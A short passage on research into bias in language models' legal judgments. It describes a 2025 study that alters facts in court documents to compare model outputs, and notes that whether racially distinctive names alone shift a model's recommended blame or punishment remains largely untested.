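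*LLMs on Trial* (2025) makes small changes to the facts in real court documents and compares the models' judgments, a method that would also work with names. Few studies appear to have directly tested whether a racially distinctive name alone changes the blame or punishment a model recommends, so that effect remains unconfirmed.
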